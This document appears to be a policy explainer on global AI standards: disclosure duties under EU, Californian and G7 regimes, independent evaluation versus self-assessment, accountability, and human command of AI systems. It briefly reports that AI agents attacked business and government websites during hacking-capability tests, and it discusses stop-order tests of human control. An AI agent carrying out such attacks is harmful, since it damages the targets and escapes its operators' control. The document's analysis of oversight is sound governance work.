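# Principles for Global AI Standards: Transparency, Independent Evaluation, Accountability and Meaningful Human Command

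## The four principles and how a principle becomes a testable requirement

Global AI standards would hold the companies that build the most capable AI systems to the same requirements in every country. No complete set exists, but the same four demands recur in statements of principle, national laws, company pledges and a few partial standards: developers should disclose what they build, outsiders should test it, someone should answer for harm, and people should stay in command. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), these demands grew stronger in 2026 after AI agents (AI systems that take many steps using tools, such as running code or using websites) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability.

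Almost nobody objects to any of the four principles, which is part of the problem with them. A company can say it supports transparency and then publish whatever it likes, and no one can show that it broke its word. The principles will change something only if someone turns them into requirements that a company can fail.

### What the four principles mean

Transparency means that a developer gives specific audiences specific information about a system and the company's precautions. This duty falls mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They fulfill it mainly through the system card, a document they publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

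Independent evaluation is assessment by an outside body that the developer does not own or govern, and whose pay and freedom to publish do not depend on what it finds. A developer that tests its own model, however carefully, is doing a self-assessment. Evaluators often test how a model behaves, while auditors check an organisation's practices and claims against stated criteria. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to that of its own staff, and may do both. Independent evaluation requires the developer to give outsiders access, and the outsiders to be competent and free of conflicts of interest. Regulators can accredit evaluators, which means formally recognising them as competent and impartial.

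Accountability means that an identifiable company or person reports what a system does, explains it and bears the consequences. Much of this depends on what counts as a serious incident, meaning an event involving an AI system whose harm or danger is large enough to trigger a duty to report it. Accountability depends more on regulators than the other principles do, because somebody outside the company has to receive the report and have the power to act on it.

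Meaningful human command is probably the most demanding of the four principles. It means that identified people with authority set a system's goals and limits, can see what it does, can stop or redirect it in time, and answer for its use. Human oversight is weaker because it requires only that people watch the system's work and have some ability to intervene. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each of a machine's targeting recommendations provides oversight but exercises very little command. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

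This list of four principles does not seem to come from any one official text. The nearest official wording is "Transparency, accountability, and human oversight", one of seven themes that the UN General Assembly set for its dialogue on AI governance in Resolution 79/325. The seven themes do not include independent evaluation. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international human rights initiative, reproduced the themes in their response to the UN's consultation.

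### Principles, standards, laws and pledges

People use the words "principle", "standard", "law" and "voluntary pledge" loosely, but the documents they describe differ in how precise the text is and in what happens to someone who ignores it. A principle expresses an aim in general terms. A standard states requirements precisely enough for someone to check whether a company meets them, a process called conformity assessment. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A law binds everyone it covers, with penalties for violations, though its text may be as vague as that of any principle. A voluntary pledge is a company's promise about its own conduct, which the company can take back.

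The best-known principles are in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, revised the text in 2023 and 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, counts 47 governments that adhere to it. Transparency and accountability each have their own principle. Human command is covered in separate clauses, including one on "capacity for human agency and oversight" and one from the 2024 revision on mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Independent evaluation is missing, as the OECD lists "test, evaluate, verify and validate" among the activities in an AI system's life but does not specify who should do the testing. The OECD's policy observatory has since published *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation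 gap*, which describes an emerging consensus that the gap must be closed promptly.

The OECD's Recommendation is a set of principles under the narrower definition of a standard used here, although the OECD calls it "the first intergovernmental standard on AI". OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, and the governments that adhere are expected only to do their best to follow them. On transparency, the Recommendation says that those who build or run AI systems should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". Both a candid developer and an evasive one could claim to comply with that. It is also a little unclear whom the principles address. The OECD directs them at all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life, while AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy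 documents, classes the text as applying primarily to government.

A text that dozens of governments can accept will be general. The OECD also recommends that governments promote global technical standards, which would supply the detail. Its observatory promotes an "hourglass" model that runs from principles through an organisation's processes to controls on the system itself. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has the same problem on a larger scale. Its 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics covers all 194 member states, and ITU notes that "fairness" and "accountability" in it remain open to interpretation in different contexts.

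The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems from outside, issued the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. *Governance*, a page from Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. Its clauses are precise enough for critics to find specific gaps, which is an advantage over a general statement such as "evaluators should be independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also found that an evaluator must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but that nothing expressly bars a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

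In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluation. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems more directly. The EU amended it in 2026 through a package named the Digital Omnibus, according to the law firm White & Case. According to ITU's summary, the act requires risk assessment, detailed documentation, traceability and human oversight for systems that the EU classes as high-risk.

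At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a pledge at the White House that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) interpreted the pledge as a sign that the government would not regulate AI for now, and reported that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and are in a weaker position than the companies. Two weeks earlier, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, had argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are a start, but security and safety need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

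### Six things a requirement must state

An outsider can check a requirement when its text settles six matters:

1. who must act;
2. what they must do, and by when;
3. what record proves that they did it;
4. what counts as passing;
5. who checks;
6. what follows from failure.

Each omission lets a company avoid the requirement. If the text does not say who must act, the developer of a model and the firm that sells a product built on it can each claim the other is responsible. If there is no record, the checker has to take the company's word. As NPR describes it, the White House pledge specifies who must act and, very roughly, what they must do. It mentions a checker but does not specify who chooses one. California legislated on verification bodies before it had settled what a good audit is. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the governor asked a group of experts to recommend, in November,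 whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit.

Take the sentence "AI systems should be transparent" through all six.

A software system cannot owe anyone a duty, so the requirement must name an organization that does. This could be the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or the hospital or bank that uses the product, and each knows different things. The company that trained the model usually holds the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, so the duty for that information belongs to the frontier developer. But the threshold "at or near the highest capability" rises as models improve, and a company could argue in good faith that it no longer meets it. A regulator could settle the question by publishing a list of frontier developers.

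To make "be transparent" testable, a standard has to specify an act and a deadline. For example, it could require the developer to publish a system card by the day it first gives customers the model. The card must identify the exact version and report every dangerous-capability test the company ran on it, with the results and the test conditions, including which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. The card must include every test because a company that can choose which ones to report can mislead readers even when everything it reports is accurate.

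The published card is a record, but it proves only that a card exists. To show that the card is accurate, the developer also has to keep the test logs for a fixed period.

The hardest part of a requirement to write is the criterion for passing. As a rule of thumb, two competent checkers working separately should reach the same verdict. "The card contains every required item, and every result matches the logs" comes close to meeting that standard, whereas "meaningful information" does not. But a card can pass and still tell a reader little about danger, because the criterion covers completeness and accuracy, not the quality of the tests. Test quality needs its own requirement, and nobody yet knows how to write a very good one. AI companies and outside evaluators both told NPR that evaluation science falls far short of ensuring that systems always behave as people intend.

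A developer that compares its own card with its own logs is assessing itself. An accredited evaluator with access to the logs could do the comparison instead and send the result to the regulator. The regulator would not need to repeat the work but should be able to ask for the logs.

Finally, failing to meet the requirement must have a consequence. The developer might have to correct the card within two weeks or face a fine. Without any consequence, the text is only a pledge. A standard can carry consequences even without a law behind it, since a company that fails to meet it might lose a certificate or breach a contract with a customer who insisted on the standard.

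An illustrative version, with invented periods, would read:

> A company on the regulator's list of frontier developers must publish a system card by the day it first gives customers access to a model. The card must identify the model version and report every dangerous-capability test the company ran on it, with conditions and results. The company must keep the test logs for five years. An accredited evaluator must compare the card with the logs and report to the regulator. The card passes if it contains every required item and every result matches the logs. If the card fails, the company must correct it within 14 days. If the company does not, the regulator may fine it.

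The requirement uses more than a hundred words in place of five, but it covers much less. It does not help people who do not know they are dealing with a machine, or people who want to challenge a decision an AI system made about them. The OECD principle covers both. Each would need its own requirement with its own six answers, so the principle remains useful as a list of the requirements the drafters still have to write.

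Some subjects are also too new to specify this way. In 2025 ITU found no formal standard for how AI agents communicate with each other, for the security of the interfaces through which they use tools, or for limits on systems that modify themselves. It contrasted "trailing-edge" work, meaning management and process standards for well-established problems, with attempts to codify every frontier risk. On that view, rules about publishing and record-keeping should be ready well before rules about how agents behave. But requirements for human command can be set before agent behaviour is fully understood. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence systems, proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. An evaluator could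 test interruption by giving a stop order and measuring how long the system takes to stop.

### Who asks for these principles now

Four open letters from the second half of 2026 give a fair picture of the demand: *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) and *Trust Needs Evidence*. Pielemeier (2026) compared them in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. He directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the first letter, so he is a participant as well as an observer.

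| Letter | Date (2026) | Who organised or wrote it | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July | Employees of frontier AI companies, with support from two nonprofits | 1,386 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
| *Minimum Conditions* | September | AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 | Frontier companies should embed outside evaluators, on stated conditions |
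| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October | Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 | Independent evaluation, with shared standards that make results comparable across countries |
| *Centering Human Rights* | October | MAP-AI, a project on wider participation in AI governance | 84, mostly from the global majority | Rights-centred work by all parties on transparency, oversight and accountability |

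All four respond to how fast AI capabilities are growing and treat independent oversight as essential. All except *Pacing the Frontier* call for shared standards.

The two letters differ in whom they address and what they ask for. The company employees address the US government and want the option of slowing down; their statement contains no rule on disclosure or evaluation. The evaluators address the companies and set five conditions for them to meet. The two sets of demands are compatible, but meeting one would not meet the other. A developer could satisfy all five conditions without slowing down, and a government could acquire the means to slow the whole industry while outside evaluators still lacked access. The evaluators come closest to a checkable requirement, for instance where they rule out any payment that depends on the findings, which someone could check in a contract. Human command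 gets the least attention in the two letters. The employees warn of capabilities that outrun "our ability to understand or control" the systems but do not say who should be able to stop one, and none of the evaluators' conditions covers human command.

Pielemeier sees a lack of coordination in the small overlap among signatories and the groups' separate organising. That is a fair criticism of strategy. But the separate organising is also some evidence that people want independent oversight, because company staff, professional evaluators, think-tank researchers and human rights advocates came to support it without much help from one another.

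Support for independent evaluation in particular extends well beyond the letters. Jefferson Public Radio, citing Finland's foreign ministry, reported that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement in favour of it. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) found that participants in their dialogue generally agreed on the need for evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes. IHRB, a human rights body, pairs third-party verification with mandatory disclosure of incidents in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and asks governments to align their audit standards. Most of the work of turning such statements into usable text remains to be done. After a summit on AI standards in Seoul, the Global Network Initiative described the task in *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* as translating the summit's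 commitments into concrete standards.

### How the four depend on one another

A standard that covered only one of the four principles would work badly, because each relies on the others. Evaluation depends on disclosure, because an evaluator who does not know which version of a model customers will get, or what safeguards surround it, cannot tell what a test result applies to. Disclosure is not enough by itself, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions in its title. Accountability depends on evaluation, because a regulator who wants to penalise a company for hiding a danger has to show that the danger existed and that the company knew. Command depends on accountability, because an operator who bears no responsibility for a system has little reason to stop it when stopping is expensive. Accountability also depends on command. Military Times reported that witnesses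 before Congress described people who remain formally responsible for a military strike without the information or time to challenge the machine's recommendation, which makes them accountable for something they never had command over. None of these links is absolute. A court can hold a company liable even if no outsider ever evaluated the system, but in that case the evidence comes from an accident that has already happened.

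## Transparency: what developers disclose, to whom and when

A developer usually knows more about its own model than anyone else, at least until the model has been on sale for a while. The public, regulators, outside evaluators, and customers who build products on the model all need some of that knowledge. They need different parts of it at different times, so one published document can't serve them all.

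### Four audiences and four moments

Members of the public need enough information to judge whether a company's claims are credible and whether it kept its promises. This includes a plain account of the main risks, test results and safeguards, in a form that allows comparison between companies. In practice, journalists and researchers do most of this reading for them. A regulator needs the details that the company would prefer to keep private, early enough to act on them. An evaluator needs the exact version of the model, its safeguard settings and earlier test results, ideally weeks before release. A customer mostly wants to know what the model is unsuitable for and when it is about to change. If a firm sells software that summarises medical records, an unannounced update to the underlying model could change the software's error rate overnight.

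Before training, a developer can disclose only plans and forecasts, which probably only a regulator can use. Once the model is trained, the company may run it on its own systems, for instance to write code, well before selling access. The agents that attacked business and government websites in 2026 did so during tests, so a disclosure duty that begins at release starts too late for that kind of harm. At release, all four audiences need information. After a change to the model, they need to know whether the old test results still apply.

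### Three sets of duties side by side

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool that independent experts drafted to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories listed on the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

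California's law SB 53 sets out its disclosure duties in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Some apply to every frontier developer and others only to "large" ones, which the law defines by revenue. The third set comes from the Hiroshima code of conduct, which grew out of Japan's 2023 presidency of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow the code.

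| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Binding law | Voluntary |
| Safety framework | **Confidential:** full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approval. **Public:** a summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | **Public:** full text, minus redactions (large developers only) | **Public:** answers about the organisation's risk management |
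| Report on each model | **Confidential:** Model Report to the AI Office by release. **Public:** a summary, on the same condition | **Public:** transparency report by release | None; the questions concern the organisation |
| Internal use | **Confidential:** past and expected uses, inside the Model Report | **Confidential:** risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months (large developers only) | Nothing beyond the yearly report |
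| After changes | **Confidential:** updated Model Report before a material change reaches the market, and usually every six months for the most capable models | **Public:** new report for a substantially modified model; revised framework, with reasons, within 30 days | **Public:** new report every year |
| Customers who build on the model | **Confidential:** documentation, plus answers to further requests, normally within 14 days | Public report only | Public report only |
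| Protection against false reports | Records kept for at least ten years, for the AI Office to request | Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Company attests that its answers are accurate |

Under the EU Code, companies write far more than the public is likely to see. The framework describes a company's general method: the risk levels it recognises, the safeguards required at each level, and who is responsible. In it, the company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk level its existing models have reached. This estimate gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, some warning before or during training.

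The Model Report covers a particular model. Under the European Commission text, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must give all test results relevant to the risks, describe how it ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This comes close to the illustrative requirement to report every dangerous-capability test, although the word "relevant" leaves the company some choice. The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user writes anything). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes this as formalising a practice that OpenAI and Anthropic had already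 begun with their own documents.

The Code is weaker on internal use. Companies must run lighter tests during development, but the full Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. A company could keep a model for its own staff indefinitely without writing one.

California requires developers to disclose less detail but to publish more of it. The basic transparency report has seven items, most of them undemanding: the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, though the law doesn't require them to use any. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only large developers must publish a safety framework.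 A system card that contains the required items meets the reporting duties.

California also has the better rule on internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. They may propose a different "reasonable schedule", and the law does not define how long a reasonable interval can be.

The Hiroshima process reveals the least about individual models. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the code's 11 actions into questions about an organisation's practices, in areas such as risk assessment and incident reporting. A company could probably answer them all without disclosing any test results. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest to the accuracy of their own answers. Nobody certifies the answers, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting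 system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that the OECD does not treat a listing on its site as an endorsement.

The first round produced 25 reports, a small number for a process meant to be global. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, designed to attract more small and medium-sized companies. Their participation may spread good habits, but it reveals little about the most dangerous models, which small companies rarely build.

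### What companies disclose in practice

The longest-running measure of what developers actually disclose is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, against 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that one indicator in the first edition was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports for another six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

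In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and how people use the models after release and with what effects.

The fall of 18 points probably overstates how much companies retreated. The researchers added indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would be about 45, so the new entrants explain part of the drop but not most of it. The averages alone don show how much of the rest is due to the harder test and how much to a real decline. Still, it seems safe to conclude that disclosure is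 no longer improving as it did between 2023, when the average was 37, and 2024.

The index also gives companies credit for disclosures that have little to do with catastrophic risk, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than anyone else's. Developers have since released successors to the scored models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

Nobody appears to have published a full check of 2026 system cards against the European or Californian duties, but two pieces of work from late 2025 address part of this question. One of them, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The frameworks often did not make clear who had the final decision. The median score for having a dedicated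 executive risk officer was 0%.

These findings matter for California because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. If a framework commits a company only to "consider" a pause, the company can carry on without breaking its word or the law. The scoring predates the law's start in January 2026, so some companies may have tightened their wording since. But the law also gives them a reason to loosen it, because the state can now enforce firm promises.

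*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published test details for eight companies' models with the EU Code's rule on elicitation, which means working to draw out the most a model can do. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The comparison is useful but cannot establish a breach, because a company may send the missing detail to the AI Office in confidence, and three of the eight companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are Chinese firms that never signed the Code. This is a built-in drawback of the European design, since outsiders can see that a public document lacks detail but cannot tell whether the company broke a rule.

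### Checking one claim

Readers need to know how a test was scored to interpret its result. The Future of Life Institute comparison records that Anthropic reported "pass@5" results for some weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. A pass@5 score is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Reporting pass@5 is therefore more cautious than reporting a single-attempt score when a persistent attacker might keep trying.

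Suppose the company concludes from such results that the model falls short of a dangerous level of ability. To check that conclusion, a reader would need:

- the exact version tested, and whether customers get the same one;
- the tools the model had, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the tasks, or a description good enough for an expert to judge their difficulty;
- the scoring rule, and who or what applied it;
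- the number of attempts, the limits on each, and the single-attempt score;
- the scores of skilled people on the same tasks;
- a random sample of the model's full answers;
- the score that would have counted as dangerous, with evidence that the company fixed it before the test.

The AI Office should receive most of this in a Model Report. The last item is harder even for the Office, because a company must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and by then it may already have the results. The public is entitled only to "high-level descriptions" in Europe and to summaries in California. Ordinary readers can check that a card is complete and consistent, but they have to rely on someone with more access to tell them whether it is true.

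### Trade secrets, security and overload

Developers have reasons to withhold some of this information. A rival that learned how a company selects its training data or uses its computing power could copy the method without paying for the research. This argument is much weaker for the results of safety tests, which reveal little about how to build a model. IBM's score suggests that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

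Staged access answers much of the trade-secret objection, and the EU Code already uses it. The Code's documentation form marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for customers. The AI Office gets a model's exact number of parameters (the values it learns in training), while national authorities and customers get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Customers learn what hardware they need but not how the company designed the training. Even the AI Office receives items on this form only on request, and it must state the legal basis and purpose for each request. Developers send the Office the Model Report without being asked.

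The security objection deserves more weight. A detailed account of how a model helped with a step towards a weapon, or of how someone got past a safeguard, could help the next attacker. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may train on them. These are good reasons to withhold material from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect it. A government office holding every major developer's unredacted reports would be an attractive target for spies. The EU Code cites the AI Act's requirement that recipients maintain adequate cybersecurity, which is right in principle but will be hard to meet.

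Many security reasons for redaction also expire, because describing a flaw does much less harm once the company has fixed it. Yet neither the Code nor California's SB 53 puts a time limit on redaction. SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify each redaction, as far as the underlying concern permits, and to keep the full text for five years. The Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial and security material from their public summaries without giving reasons.

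A better rule would combine these features and add an expiry date. Each removal would leave a visible mark in the text, such as this invented one:

> Removed: method for bypassing the biology filter. Reason: public safety. Full text held by the regulator. Publish or renew by 1 March 2027.

A company could still redact embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret. Someone with the unredacted text, most obviously the regulator, would have to check a sample of redactions against the stated reasons.

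Developers can bury important facts in long documents, sometimes on purpose. This is a problem of format and does not justify withholding the facts, because specialists read the details and tell everyone else. A fixed order of contents helps, as does a list of changes since the last version, which the Code requires for updated Model Reports. The Code's form also recommends lengths, from 20 words on a model's architecture to 400 on its training process.

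Information overload may be a bigger problem for regulators than for the public. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Without changes like these, regulators could lack the time to read the reports they receive, even if companies comply fully.

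### What regulators and evaluators should disclose

When companies report in confidence, the public has to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them, so regulators need disclosure duties too. Each year the AI Office could publish how many Model Reports it received, how many arrived late, how often it asked for more information and how many redactions it rejected. None of these figures would expose a trade secret. The AI Office could also explain its main decisions in general terms and disclose any financial ties between its staff and the companies they oversee.

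From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the Legislature every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. This may be the only official account that outsiders get, because the companies' own incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. Since the yearly report covers only incidents, the public would still not know whether companies had submitted the confidential summaries on internal use.

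Evaluators should disclose who pays them, which developers they have worked for or are negotiating with, what access they had, and whether the company could change or delay what they published. The transparency index is a decent example. Wan and colleagues state on the first page that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies they scored, in October 2025. They add that the scores were final by then and that a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Bommasani was also vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU Code's transparency chapter. That is not improper, but it makes the index and the Code less independent of each other as views of what companies should disclose.

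## How independent evaluation differs from self-assessment

Standards bodies sort assessments by who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that supplies a product checks it, so a developer's tests of its own model are first-party however rigorous they are. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using the product, as when a bank tests a model before building a loan service on it. A third-party assessor is independent of both the supplier and the users.

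People who write about AI use "third-party" loosely, for almost anyone outside the company. The term covers both a public institute that the developer has no power over and a consultancy that the developer chose, pays and can drop next year. The consultancy is not an independent evaluator if its pay or its freedom to publish depends on its findings.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set a stricter standard, under which evaluators must be free of undue influence from whoever supplies the computing power, data and model access, and must be able to repeat their tests over time. An evaluator can be independent of the developer and still rely on someone else's computers. One of the paper's examples is a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated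 test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

Companies still conduct most of the testing they report themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, several developers used the same ones, and some evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The count covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the true share of internal evaluations could differ. IPIE's *Recommendations for a Global AI Auditing Framework* (2024), by a 16-member expert panel, reports that audits of AI systems in general also rarely involved independent auditors.

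### Six points of comparison

When outsiders take part, the developer usually invites or hires them. Either way, the developer controls the terms, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. This arrangement falls between self-assessment and full independence, so it has its own column.

| | Self-assessment | Outsider on the developer's terms | Independent evaluation |
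|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions? | The developer | The developer, or both sides by negotiation | The evaluator, within limits that a law or standard sets |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, a charity or a government | Someone whose payments do not depend on the findings |
| Who has access? | Staff, to nearly everything | The evaluator, to whatever the developer grants | The evaluator, to what the question requires |
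| Who controls publication? | The developer | Whoever the contract favours | The evaluator, apart from justified redactions |
| Who checks the checker? | Managers or an internal audit team | Often nobody | An outside body that reviews samples of the work |
| Who bears the cost of a bad finding? | The developer, and perhaps the staff who found it | The developer, and the evaluator if it loses future work | The developer |

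The cost of a bad finding probably matters most, because it gives people a reason to misuse their control over everything else. A hired evaluator does not lose sales when a bad finding delays a release, but it may lose its next contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and if one agency didn't give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to another.

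Evaluators who charge nothing face a similar problem, since the developer can decline to invite them back. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on scientists who depend on industry infrastructure and feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even when nobody censors them. Outsiders who test a model uninvited may face legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop saw a need for legal protections.

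Choosing the questions gives a company nearly as much power over the result. It might measure whether a model finds security flaws in one attempt, but not what the model can do with a day of computing time. Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to record, before testing starts, the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needs, and to justify any later change. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result. Otherwise a developer could gain by refusing access, because an evaluator who never saw the logs cannot report what was in them.

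The gap in access between outside evaluators and company staff may narrow in Europe. A draft EU rule, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed, would give evaluators under the AI Act every level of access that a company's own employees have.

### What developers do better themselves

Developers have advantages in testing their own models. Their staff know how they trained the model, where earlier versions failed and which results looked odd. They can test a half-trained model one day and change the training the next, while an outsider might still be negotiating a contract. If the company uses a model internally before any outsider sees it, the company's own tests are the only protection until then.

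In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones at the time. It also passed on a software trade group's warning that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. The warning is self-serving but plausible, and it supports giving internal assessments to evaluators in confidence rather than keeping evaluators out. NTIA itself concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, partly because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders.

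Independent evaluators still start from the developer's assessment, mostly to save time. An evaluator with three weeks cannot rebuild a company's whole test programme, but given the test plan, the logs and the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, it can look for the weakest part of the assessment and focus there. It might rerun a sample of tests or try an attack that nobody in the company had considered.

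The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's expertise. But evaluators may also adopt the company's view of the problem. If they work through the company's list of dangers, they may miss one that the list omits, so a standard should reserve some of their time for tests they choose themselves.

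### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that an auditor's terms of work change its findings comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half of the plants, which the researchers picked at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

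- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, even though the researchers had changed only the audits and not the pollution limits.

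An example with invented figures suggests why the changes would reinforce one another. Suppose an evaluator's yearly contract is worth $1 million, and a bad finding cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. An honest bad finding then costs the evaluator $400,000 on average. If back-checks catch one false report in five, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $2 million before honesty is the more profitable choice, because a fifth of $2 million is $400,000. If somebody else assigns the work without considering the findings, honesty costs the evaluator nothing, and a small penalty is enough.

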